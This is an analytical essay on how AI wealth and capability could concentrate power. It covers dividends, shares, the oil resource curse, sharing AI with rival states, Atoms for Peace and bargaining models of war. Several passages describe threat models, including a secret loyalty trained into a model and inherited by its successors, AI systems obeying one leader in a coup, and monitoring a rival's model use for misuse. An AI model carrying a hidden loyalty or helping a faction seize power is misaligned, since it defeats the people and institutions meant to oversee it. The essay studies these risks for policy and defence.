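A citizen who lives on an AI dividend is in much the same position as a country that lives on payments from an AI leader, because someone else can cut off the money. The dividend may cover food and rent without giving its recipients any say over the police or the army.

### The same money with three different owners

Suppose a company in a country with 100 million adults earns $200 billion a year from AI. The money could go to the country's adults at $2,000 each, stay with the company, or go to the government.

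Citizens with $2,000 each would struggle to turn their money even into organised pressure. Suppose a ruler is closing newspapers in a country of 100 million adults, and a $10 billion campaign would stop it. If a free press is worth $1,000 to each adult, the campaign is worth $100 billion in total and would cost them only $100 each. But one person's $100 might raise the chance of success by only one in 100 million, so giving it is worth a thousandth of a cent to the giver. Anyone who keeps the $100 still gets the free press if the others pay. As the economist Jonathan Weigel argued on a World Bank blog, political action burdens the individual but benefits the public, so many people may prefer to leave it to others. Raising an armed group is harder still, because its members also risk prison.

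A company's chief executive can commit billions after one board meeting. The law forbids spending it on a private army, and employees who saw one forming could resign or tell reporters. But *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) mentions a legal route to power, in which a company with a monopoly on the best AI "outgrows the state". If the company produces 5% of national output and grows by 30% a year while the rest of the economy grows by 3%, it will produce half of national output after about 13 years. It could then legally buy most of the country's land, factories and media. The paper doesn't estimate how likely this is. Taxes or competitors could stop the company from growing that large.

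A government already has soldiers, police and courts, so it can spend the $200 billion on force directly. A faction inside the government may need far less money. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. Paying 1,000 soldiers $100,000 each would cost $100 million, or 0.05% of the country's AI income. Money can't so easily keep the rest of the army from intervening, because that may depend on whether soldiers fear bloodshed or think the coup has already won. How much coercive power money buys inside a country therefore depends much more on who cooperates than on what the force costs.

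### Rulers who needed taxpayers and soldiers

Many historians think citizens won political rights because rulers needed their cooperation. In the sociologist Charles Tilly's account, as summarised by the think tank ODI, wars became so expensive that European rulers had to bargain with the people who could pay for them. Ross (2004), in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?*, likewise describes monarchs who gave up some authority to parliaments in exchange for new taxes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that states needed motivated soldiers and educated workers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend the vote.

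Boucoyannis (2015) disputes this history in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*. She argues that representation emerged where the state was already strong, not because weak rulers needed money. If she is right, a ruler's need for taxes is not enough to produce a parliament. The state must also be strong enough to make powerful people pay, which might be difficult with a very rich AI company.

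Modern evidence comes from Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government sent tax collectors door to door in randomly chosen neighbourhoods where most residents had never paid a formal tax. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) compares these neighbourhoods with the rest of the city's 356. The share of owners who paid property tax rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Residents also became about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting or send the government an evaluation of its work, a 31% increase. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income.

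People who had paid the tax were no more likely to take part than people who had only been registered. Many came to the meetings to demand better services before they would pay, and one asked why anyone should pay a government that did nothing about erosion. The experiment did not measure whether the government gave in to these demands, but it suggests that much of a taxpayer's influence comes from being able to withhold money, which someone who only receives a dividend cannot do.

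The source of public money also seems to affect how well officials spend it. *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez, 2016) compares property tax revenue with oil royalties in Colombian municipalities. Tax revenue jumped when a national agency revalued a town's buildings, and royalties rose and fell with the world oil price. An increase in tax revenue improved schooling, health cover and water at least ten times as much as an equal increase in royalties, although the law reserved the royalties for those services. Extra royalties also made it more likely that a watchdog would remove the mayor for misconduct. All these towns had elected mayors, so voting alone did not make officials spend the oil money well.

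### Rulers who have oil

If rulers bargain because they need taxpayers, rulers with large incomes of their own should bargain less. Political scientists call this the political resource curse. One of the best tests of it is *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), which followed 36 countries past their peak in oil production. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. Before the peak, the oil countries and the others had followed parallel trends, which makes it less likely that the oil countries would have democratised anyway.

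Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the idea of a "resource curse" that makes resource-rich countries more authoritarian. A country with bad government may attract little investment except in oil, so it will look as if oil caused the bad government. To avoid this problem, they compared each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no such curse.

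Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The big oil change* (2014). They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but found a pronounced resource curse from about 1980. In the 1970s many developing countries nationalised their oil industries, and their governments began to collect profits that had previously gone elsewhere. Lall (2017) reached the same conclusion after treating missing data differently. The later studies are more convincing because they explain why the effect appeared when it did. They also imply that having a valuable resource does less damage than letting the government collect the income from it.

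Even then, rulers don't all behave alike. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) uses a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 a person a year from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear of revolt, which leads some rulers to build welfare states. Omanis got clinics and schools but still could not form a political party.

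### When the state no longer needs its people

Drago and Laine expect AI to have an effect similar to oil's, and they call this effect the intelligence curse. If AI does most of the work, governments can fund themselves with taxes from AI companies, and educating or employing citizens no longer brings in revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. They suggest watching whether OECD countries' budgets start to resemble Saudi Arabia's.

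Strikes would be much less effective if a government depended less on workers. Suppose taxes on workers supply 60% of its revenue. If the whole workforce stops for a month, the government loses about 5% of its yearly revenue. If taxes on workers supply only 12%, the same strike costs it about 1%, and AI may keep hospitals and power stations running.

AI income also has no obvious equivalent of an oil peak. If oil states became more democratic because their wells declined, a state funded by AI might never face that pressure. But competition could erode AI profits more easily than oil profits. Several companies selling similar AI models might push prices down until little profit was left to tax, so the comparison with oil works best if one or two companies dominate the market.

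Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without anybody plotting to take it. Ministries, companies and armies would replace people with AI because it was cheaper or better, and those that refused would fall behind. Citizens might keep a good income through capital or a universal basic income, and they might keep voting. But AI would draft the laws, run the offices and advise the politicians, and the government would have less reason to care what voters wanted. In a worse version, AI companies would bid up the price of land and energy until even a generous dividend might not cover necessities.

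Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story includes almost no resistance. In gradual scenarios, each change makes the next one easier, but real societies also produce protest movements, new parties and laws that slow a technology down. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause a political upheaval before the technology arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose their influence without a fight. It gives less assurance that they would resist early enough, while the state still needs workers and soldiers and protesters therefore have much more bargaining power.

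### Coups without soldiers

A coup could remove citizens' influence much faster. Between 1950 and 2010 there were more than 200 successful coups, but very few in mature democracies, where soldiers tend to stay loyal to the constitution and expect others to do the same. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this protection in three ways:

- A head of state could insist that military or government AI obey him personally, and then use it to replace the people who might have refused an illegal order.
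- Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model. That model would help to build its successors and pass the loyalty on, until an army bought one.
- A few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to hack military robots, design weapons or plan a takeover.

The first two routes need AI that has already replaced many officials or soldiers. No army is close to replacing many of its soldiers, since humanoid robots are still scarce and even cheap drones mostly need human pilots. The danger may come sooner in government offices. Today, a ruler who wants to investigate every opponent's taxes needs thousands of inspectors, any of whom could talk to a journalist. With AI, a small staff could do much of that work.

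The third route could also begin early, since AI has become very good at hacking. But a hacker can take over only connected, automated systems, so an army that still relies on people leaves less to seize.

### Would a dividend protect anyone?

The case for dividends is that money helps people defend their rights. If 1% of adults in the example gave half their dividend to the opposition, they would raise $1 billion a year for parties, lawyers and newspapers. Savings also make it easier to refuse an order, because a police officer who resigns can still pay the rent. These uses depend on courts that will hear a case and elections in which votes are counted honestly. A dividend strengthens such institutions where they exist, but it can't easily replace them.

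The government can also withhold payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money, which cut each resident's payment to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. A candidate who promised full dividends won the next election for governor, but the state has usually paid less than the old formula would give.

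A government may prefer to cut off only its opponents' access to money. In February 2022 Canada used emergency powers against protesters who were blocking central Ottawa, and banks froze more than 200 accounts within days. A federal court ruled that the government had acted unreasonably, but not until January 2024. In a country without independent courts, the protesters might have had nowhere to appeal.

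A larger dividend makes citizens richer but also easier to threaten with its loss. Someone who earns $50,000 from a job would lose about 4% of their income if a $2,000 dividend stopped. If AI takes the job and the dividend rises to $40,000, the same person would lose all of their income.

### Shares that carry votes

Citizens could instead own part of the AI companies. A government would then have to seize property to stop the income, which is usually harder than changing a budget. As shareholders, citizens could also vote on who runs the company.

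Scattered owners often fail to use their votes, for the same reason they fail to fund campaigns. Suppose citizens together hold 40% of a company's votes and its founder holds 10%. If one citizen in ten votes, those who vote cast only 4%, and the founder outvotes them. Companies can also separate votes from ownership. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls about 60% of its votes. If a public fund holds the shares for everyone, citizens no longer have to organise, but whoever appoints the fund's managers controls the votes.

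People may also sell their shares. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many were short of money and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few businessmen gained control of much of Russian industry, partly through later auctions. A ban on selling would prevent this, but poor citizens could then not sell to raise cash in an emergency.

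Even well-organised shareholders control only the company. They could vote against building a weapon or a surveillance system, but they could not stop a president from giving orders to AI that the army already has.

### Limits on who commands AI forces

Davidson and colleagues propose rules that directly limit who can command AI. No single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, so orders would pass through several officials or need approval from more than one. The systems would refuse illegal orders, and government AI would not work for a political party.

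Suppose an army has 100,000 armed drones and no officer can command more than 1,000. A plotter would need at least 51 officers to control most of the drones. But if one company's model runs every drone, a plotter could bypass all the officers at once through a single secret loyalty or software flaw. Davidson and colleagues therefore want armies to buy from several independent suppliers. Even this fails if the suppliers all used the same company's AI to design their systems.

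It's also hard to write a rule for a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court each say the other is breaking the law. A machine that obeys the president could support a coup, while one that judges for itself might refuse a lawful order in wartime. A leader might also use an emergency to suspend the limits. Davidson and colleagues hope that contracts with AI companies and oversight by legislatures would make it harder for a leader to do this alone.

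| Safeguard | What citizens gain | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cash dividend | Money for parties, courts and media, and savings to fall back on | The government stops paying everyone, or only its opponents |
| Shares with votes | Income that property law protects, and influence over the company | Few owners vote, many sell, or the founder holds special shares |
| Limits on command | Protection against a small group using AI forces to seize power | A leader suspends them, or the AI has a secret loyalty |

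Limits on command do the most to prevent a coup, but they give citizens no income and do little about the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Dividends and shares help pay for the parties, lawyers and journalists who would notice if a leader tried to remove the limits. A country could adopt all three, and the order may matter. When Norway found oil in the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905. Its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and Norwegians can still vote out the government that manages it.

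MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreements to share power may be possible only before AI progress speeds up sharply. Before then, nobody knows who will end up in control, so even powerful people have a reason to accept limits that would protect them from a rival. Citizens also have more bargaining power while the government still needs them to pay taxes and serve in the army.

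## Can benefits be designed so that they stay civilian?

A country's laws can limit who commands its police, its army and their AI systems. The leader in the ministers' deal can't write laws for its rival, but it can choose what to hand over and on what terms. Instead of paying $200 billion in cash, it could send medicines, pay only for hospitals, or let the rival use a model that stays on the leader's computers. Whether such a benefit stays civilian depends on what the rival could divert, whether the leader would notice, and whether the leader could take it back.

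### Seven things a leader could share

The table lists the benefits roughly in order of how easily they can be turned into power, starting with the hardest. Model weights, in the last row, are a model's learned parameters. Anyone who has them can run the model and change it.

| What the leader shares | What the rival could divert | How the leader might notice | Can the leader withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
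| Finished goods | Medicines to army hospitals, electricity to arms factories | Delivery records and visits | Only future deliveries and spare parts |
| Tied money | Kickbacks, and the rival's own money that the payment frees | Audits, which miss the freed money | Yes, until the rival spends it |
| Free money | All of it | By watching the whole military budget | Only future payments |
| Narrow AI models | Little, unless the task has a military version | Hardly at all if the rival has a copy | Not if the rival has a copy |
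| Monitored access to a general model | Help with hacking, intelligence and weapons design | Records of what users ask | Yes, within hours |
| Computing hardware | Any AI work the chips can do | Inspections can find the chips but may not reveal their use | Only repairs and new chips |
| Model weights | Everything the model can do | Hardly at all | No |

The risk of sharing unrestricted cash is the hardest to judge because it depends on what the recipient can buy. Cash is much more dangerous than a crop-disease model if a rival can buy chips and weapons on an open market, but if nobody will sell them, cash may be safer than the model to share with an army that needs chips.

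Rivals already share some useful things. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit so that satellites don't collide. China might use a warning to save a military satellite, but a collision would scatter debris that endangers American satellites too.

There is a long record of tying money to approved uses. From 1996 to 2003 the United Nations let Iraq sell oil as long as the proceeds went into a UN account that paid mainly for food, medicine and other approved goods. Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil. An inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former Federal Reserve chairman, found that Saddam Hussein's government had taken $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges and kickbacks, less than 3% of the sales. The government earned much more by smuggling oil outside the programme. The controls also hurt ordinary Iraqis. By 2002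 officials, mostly American, were holding up about $5 billion of contracts, often because they feared that goods such as pumps and chemicals had military uses.

A giver can also block money tied to civilian uses before the recipient spends it. In September 2023, as part of a deal in which Iran released five American prisoners, the United States let $6 billion of Iranian oil money move from South Korea to Qatar, where Iran could spend it only on humanitarian goods. After Hamas attacked Israel the next month, the United States and Qatar agreed to block the money, none of which Iran had spent. Iran had already released the prisoners by then, and any country considering a similar offer would notice that.

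In the guns-versus-butter models, a leader never loses by sharing technology that has only civilian uses. Narrow AI models come closest to this kind of technology, but a narrow purpose doesn't always make a model harmless. In 2022, researchers at a small American company reported that a model built to find medicines could also propose thousands of poisonous molecules.

With monitored access, the leader keeps the model on its own machines and can study how people use it. Anthropic noticed the Chinese hacking campaign this way in September 2025 and closed the accounts over about ten days. By then, a few of the break-ins had succeeded.

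Monitoring a whole country would be much harder. Suppose people in the rival country send the model a billion requests a day, 10,000 of them from military planners. A filter that catches 90% of the military requests and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would raise 9,000 correct alarms and about a million false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. The leader could detect military use more accurately by looking for patterns across whole accounts, but in doing so it would learn a great deal about the rival's ministries and companies.

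The leader can share computing power by supplying chips or by offering time on chips that it keeps. Dennis and colleagues note that a supplier can adjust or withdraw access to computers in its own data centres. Chips in the rival's data centres are harder to control. In November 2025 the American government allowed one company in each of two partner countries, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. In January 2026 the government made it possible for Nvidia to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, provided that buyers did not use it for military purposes. The American government can inspect a partner's data centre far more easily than it can check what a Chinese company does with an H200.

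### What restrictions cost the recipient

Restrictions that reassure the leader can make the benefit worth much less to the rival. Suppose unrestricted access to the leader's model would add $100 billion a year to the rival's economy. If the leader blocks most work on chemistry, biology and computer security, the gain might fall to $70 billion. If the leader can also cut off access at any time, the rival may spend $25 billion a year on a weaker model of its own as insurance, which leaves $45 billion. A rival that expected to gain $50 billion a year by staying out of the deal would accept the unrestricted offer but refuse this one.

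Some drawbacks are harder to measure in dollars. Dennis and colleagues observe that many countries want a share of AI to decide for themselves how to develop and use it. If the shared chips contain devices that let outsiders monitor them, the recipient loses some of that independence. They compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons while five kept theirs. The countries without nuclear weapons accepted the restrictions for the sake of security, but they have grown more resentful of the inequality.

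### Atoms for Peace

The best-documented attempt to share a dangerous technology for civilian use only involved nuclear technology. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries with nuclear technology should help others to use it peacefully. Under the resulting programme, Atoms for Peace, the United States trained foreign scientists, published research it had kept secret, and supplied research reactors and uranium fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was supposed to promote civilian uses of the technology and check that nobody diverted it to weapons.

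Canada made a similar offer to India. In 1956 it agreed to supply a research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States provided the heavy water the reactor needed. CIRUS started up in 1960. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but the agreements did not provide for inspections.

Reactors turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, and CIRUS made enough for roughly one bomb a year. India built its own plant to separate the plutonium. On 18 May 1974 it used plutonium from CIRUS in its first nuclear test, which it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would regard such a test as a breach of the agreement. After the test Canada stopped its nuclear aid, but it couldn't take back the reactor or the training. India ran CIRUS until 2010.

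Fourteen years passed between the reactor's start and India's test, so Canada had plenty of time to react. But Canada had no inspectors at the reactor, and India could argue that even an explosion was peaceful.

Supplier countries tightened their rules after India's test. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, already required members without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material, but India had not joined. In 1978 the United States stopped exporting nuclear technology to countries without nuclear weapons unless they accepted inspections at all their nuclear sites, including those they had built themselves. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries had formed in response to the test, adopted the same condition in 1992.

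Some American agreements went further, with the recipient also giving up making its own nuclear fuel. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center describes this as the "Gold Standard", first met in a 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates. It keeps the recipient further from a bomb but dependent on foreign suppliers. A country that dislikes those terms can try to buy from Russia, which has come to dominate reactor exports.

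Inspections don't stop a recipient from learning. The United States helped Iran's civilian nuclear programme between 1957 and 1979 and supplied a research reactor in Tehran. According to a post published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Iran's revolutionary government used fuel pellets from that reactor in secret plutonium experiments between 1988 and 1992.

### Did civilian aid spread the bomb?

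*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. This held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear aid is "proliferation-proof".

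One objection is that the causation could run the other way. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek reactors and training, so it may sign more agreements before it openly starts a weapons programme. Fuhrmann's case studies of India and Pakistan help show how aid could contribute to such a programme, but two cases are too few to show how often it does.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) found a much weaker link for nuclear power. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries built or inherited power reactors and never pursued weapons. Of the 17 countries that pursued weapons after 1954, only five had already begun a nuclear energy programme, and only Argentina had a power reactor running. Scholars still disagree about whether Argentina wanted a bomb.

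Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect, because foreign companies and inspectors visit and spies know where to look. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought one would depend heavily on a reactor from abroad. Iraq instead worked on enriching uranium, largely in secret, and was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the 1991 Gulf War stopped it.

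A nuclear energy programme also gives a country more to lose from sanctions. Miller counts 31 countries with nuclear power but only 12 that make fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A country that imports its fuel risks losing electricity if suppliers catch it building a bomb.

Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, since they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted many kinds of help, including research reactors like CIRUS, while Miller looked mainly at power stations. Training and a research reactor give a country skills and perhaps plutonium, without making its electricity depend on foreign fuel. For AI, this suggests that teaching a rival to build its own models is riskier than supplying a service it must keep buying. But the restraints Miller describes worked because reactors are easy to spot and few countries supply the fuel. A rival that can run a free open-weight model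 has much less to fear from losing access to a foreign service.

### Why AI is harder to inspect than plutonium

The IAEA measures nuclear material in kilograms, and its inspectors try to detect the loss of as little as 8 kilograms of plutonium. AI work has no such unit, and copying a model leaves the original in place. If a government copied a model from its hospitals for its army, an inspector counting the hospitals' models would find nothing missing.

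The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two properties of a technology affect whether states can agree to control it. One is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, because inspectors have to look more closely when the two are similar. The other is how widely armies and businesses use the technology, because inspecting something common may reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. They tested this argument on 24 kinds of weapons technology.

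| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: states agreed limits and needed few inspections | Warships: states agreed limits and checked them with their own intelligence |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear material: states agreed limits and accepted close inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since about 1970: states rarely agreed limits |

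Biotechnology also belongs in the bottom right. War on the Rocks gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, in a factory with commercial secrets to protect. The Biological Weapons Convention bans such weapons but still has no permanent inspection system, partly because the same equipment has both civilian and military uses and companies guard their secrets, and partly because of ordinary political disputes.

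A technology's civilian and military uses can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, and the Americans stopped asking for inspections. Satellites became harder to limit by treaty. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could reach a satellite to repair it could also disable it, and Soviet negotiators wanted any ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle.

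Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the hardest technologies to control, because armies and companies will use similar systems for almost everything. That seems right for general models, but the difficulty depends on what is shared and how. A crop-disease model has few uses, and a large data centre is easy to find, even if its work is hard to identify. When the leader gives a rival access to AI that runs on the leader's own machines, it can check for misuse without sending inspectors, but the rival has to trust the leader with its secrets.

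For technologies in the bottom right, they suggest that states limit how others use them, since limiting who has them isn't easy. For example, the leader could promise to stop paying if the rival hacked the leader's power stations, without limiting the rival's data centres. But the leader could then respond only after the damage was done, and only if it could tell who had done it.

### Chips that could prove how they are used

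If inspections fail because they reveal too much, a technical solution would have to answer the inspector's question and reveal nothing else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building such a check into AI chips. Each chip would sit in a sealed case with a second processor that checks the data going in and out. This processor could certify, for example, that nobody had used the chip to train a model above an agreed size, without revealing the model or the data. It could also block work that broke the rules.

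The leader could then put its model on sealed chips in the rival's data centres. The rival could use the model privately, and the leader could not take it away. The leader would know that the rival could not copy the model or remove its safeguards. The rival would therefore have less reason to pay for a second model as insurance, and the leader would have less reason to read the rival's requests.

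*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that states could share leading models this way to preserve the balance of power between them. Such a deal would share power between rivals, even though the recipient couldn't change the model.

The rival would also need to know who controls the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chips could stop working unless their owner installs an update every few months. If the leader alone could issue updates, it could still cut the rival off by withholding one. They therefore describe versions in which several states must approve any change.

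Even perfect chips could enforce only rules about computing. A limit on model size is fairly easy to write as such a rule, but a ban on military use is not. Aarne and Petrie note that a chip may not be able to detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is carrying parcels or bombs. The system would also not cover small models that guide drones on ordinary chips.

As of April 2025, nobody had built the whole system. Some chips could already encrypt data while working on it and confirm which software they were running, but Nvidia's version did not yet cover jobs that ran across several of its AI chips. Engineers still had to develop a case that could resist tampering by a determined government, and software that could check complicated work. Rival states would then have to trust the design and the factories.

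Petrie and colleagues thought this could take several years and hoped that American export rules would create demand for it. Those rules would have required strict security in many foreign data centres that ran the most advanced American models, but the Trump administration withdrew them in May 2025, before companies had to comply. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that helps customers see where their chips are. The software may help catch smugglers, but it doesn't show what a chip is computing.

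### Project Glasswing

Petrie and colleagues also point out that a chip can't detect whether someone searching for a software flaw wants to repair it or exploit it. Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking. Through its Project Glasswing programme, the company gave the model only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software.

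Anthropic relied heavily on its choice of users. A company that finds a flaw in its own product has a strong reason to fix it, which helps keep the use defensive. Participants found many more serious flaws that spring, though they were also searching harder.

A rival government would have mixed motives. If it found a flaw in software both countries use, it could report the flaw, or it could quietly repair its own systems and attack the leader's. The leader could ask the rival to examine only its own software, but governments and companies everywhere run many of the same programs. Project Glasswing is therefore good evidence that a company can share a dangerous ability with partners for defense, but weak evidence that it could do so with a rival.

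The restriction also didn't last long. About two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Within days, worries about those safeguards led to the American order that cut off foreign users. Even a short delay can help organisations repair their software before attackers have a similar tool. But the ministers' deal would run for many years, and a limit on one model would protect the leader only until the rival could get an equally good model elsewhere.

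## If a share does convert, can rivals still agree on a division?

No design keeps every benefit civilian, so the leader should expect its rival to turn part of any share into power. A deal is still possible, because a war would destroy things both sides want.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) begins with a simple case that fits the ministers' deal. Suppose the rival has 10% of the world's AI income and the leader has 90%. The rival would win a war 30% of the time, and the war would destroy 20% of the income. Fighting is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% to the rival, more than its current 10%, and 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% to the leader. If the leader raises the rival's share to 24%, the rival has no reason to fight and the leader keeps 76%, 20 points more than it would expect from a war. Those 20 points are the income the war would have destroyed.

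But this assumes that the rival still wins only 30% of the time after its share has more than doubled. If it spends some of the money on weapons and its chance rises to 35%, it can then demand 28%. It could promise beforehand not to, but nobody could make it keep the promise, which is known as the commitment problem.

### Small demands

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states dividing something that also makes its owner stronger. Here we call them the rival and the leader. The rival holds a share x, from 0 to 1, and p(x) is its chance of winning a war in the next period. In each period, the rival demands a new share, and the leader accepts or fights. The winner of a war takes everything permanently, and both sides suffer losses from fighting.

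If the leader fights at once, the rival's chance of winning still depends on its old share, because it has had no time to turn the new share into weapons. A period in the model is therefore about as long as the conversion lag.

Accepting a demand gives the leader another period of peace but leaves it weaker afterwards. If p(x) is continuous, a small change in the share changes the chance of winning only slightly. The rival can then always find a demand small enough that the leader is as well off accepting it as fighting. The rival also prefers this to war, because war causes losses that a deal avoids. Fearon proved that under these conditions the two states never fight.

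The size of each demand depends on c, the leader's cost of war, and on the discount factor δ, which is how much a unit of next period's income is worth today. With δ = 0.9, an income of 1 in every period is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. Suppose p(x) = x, so that a rival with 30% of the income wins 30% of the time. In each period it can then take an extra:

c(1 − δ)²

If war costs the leader one period's entire income (c = 1), this comes to 0.01. The rival would go from 30% to everything in 70 steps, and the leader would not gain by fighting at any of them. If the income had no effect on military strength, the rival could demand an extra 0.1 immediately but never more than that. Conversion therefore makes the leader willing to concede much less at a time, though the leader may eventually lose everything.

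### Balance or elimination

Whether the rival ever stops demanding more depends on how much an extra share improves its chance of winning. The outcomes below follow from Fearon's equations with δ = 0.9 and c = 1, assuming that equal shares give each side an even chance of winning.

| Gain in the rival's chance from one more point of income | Rival's starting share | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 30% | It rises and settles at 70% |
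| 1 point | 30% | It rises by one point a period to 100% |
| 2 points | 45% | It rises to 100% within about 40 periods |
| 2 points | 35% | It falls to 10% |

When an extra point of income adds only half a point to the rival's chance of winning, the leader loses income faster than it loses strength. Eventually the leader would rather fight than give up more, so the rival stops demanding more. The rival ends up with more than half because it makes every offer in this version. Fearon found that patient states in this situation approach an equal split under almost any bargaining procedure.

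When each extra percentage point of share adds two points of military power, each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. A rival that starts with 45% eventually takes everything. One that starts with 35% has to keep appeasing the leader until what it has left isn't worth fighting a war over.

A share of AI income would be most dangerous if a small advantage in AI could decide a war. The leader would want to know whether this is true before signing, but both sides might find out only after the first few payments.

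### Shares that can't be sliced

The peaceful result also requires the chance of winning to change smoothly as land changes hands. Suppose one more strip of land includes a mountain pass that raises the rival's chance from 30% to 60%. Once it held the pass, the rival would have good reason to use it to demand more. A patient leader may therefore prefer to fight before giving up anything, even though both sides would be better off if the rival could bind itself to stop at the pass.

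Czechoslovakia lost such a barrier in 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take the border region that contained its fortifications. Less than six months later, Germany occupied most of what remained.

In Fearon's model, a jump in p(x) leads to war only if the rival is also dissatisfied, meaning that it would rather fight than live with its present share forever. Otherwise the leader can refuse to change the division. Fearon concluded that this kind of war is most likely when power is moderately unequal, because states of similar strength have little reason to demand a change and a very weak state doesn't dare to.

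In Fearon's version, even a tiny jump can cause a war if the states are patient enough, because they bear the war's damage once but keep its gains forever. Powell corrected this part of the argument. If war instead destroys a fraction d of all present and future income, the jump must be at least d ÷ (1 − d) to make war certain. A war that destroyed 20% of that income would require a jump of 25 percentage points, which is probably more than an ordinary river or ridge provides.

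Adding a little more money causes no obvious jump in power, since $201 billion buys little that $200 billion doesn't. A copy of the leader's best model is more like the mountain pass, because the leader either hands over the weights or keeps them. The leader could make the jump smaller by sharing an older version or selling limited access. A rival's first data centre big enough to train a competitive model might also cause a jump, even if the rival bought it with many small payments.

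### When the leader would rather fight now

Power can also shift for reasons that have nothing to do with a concession. Suppose the leader knows that the rival's chance of winning will rise from p to p + Δ in the next period and then stay there. If the leader fights now, it expects:

(1 − p) ÷ (1 − δ) − c

If it waits, the most it can get in this period is the entire income, which is 1. Assume that the rival takes all the benefit of avoiding war from then on, so the leader's future is worth only what it could get by fighting later. Waiting is then worth at most:

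1 + δ × [(1 − p − Δ) ÷ (1 − δ) − c]

The leader prefers to fight now if the first amount is larger. Rearranging gives:

δΔ ÷ (1 − δ) > p + c(1 − δ)

The left side is what the leader would lose from the shift in all later periods. The right side is what the leader gains by waiting, which is the part of this period's income it could expect to lose in a war plus the saving from delaying the cost of war.

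With δ = 0.9, p = 0.3 and c = 1, the condition becomes 9Δ > 0.4, so the leader fights if the rival's chance will soon rise by more than about 4.4 percentage points. This threshold is so low partly because the leader expects to lose every later negotiation. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell, 2004) studies a declining state that makes the offers itself and so keeps the benefit of peace. In that case, the threshold is about 24 points if war costs both sides the same. For shifts between 4 and 24 points, the leader's decision depends on how well it expects to bargain once it is weaker.

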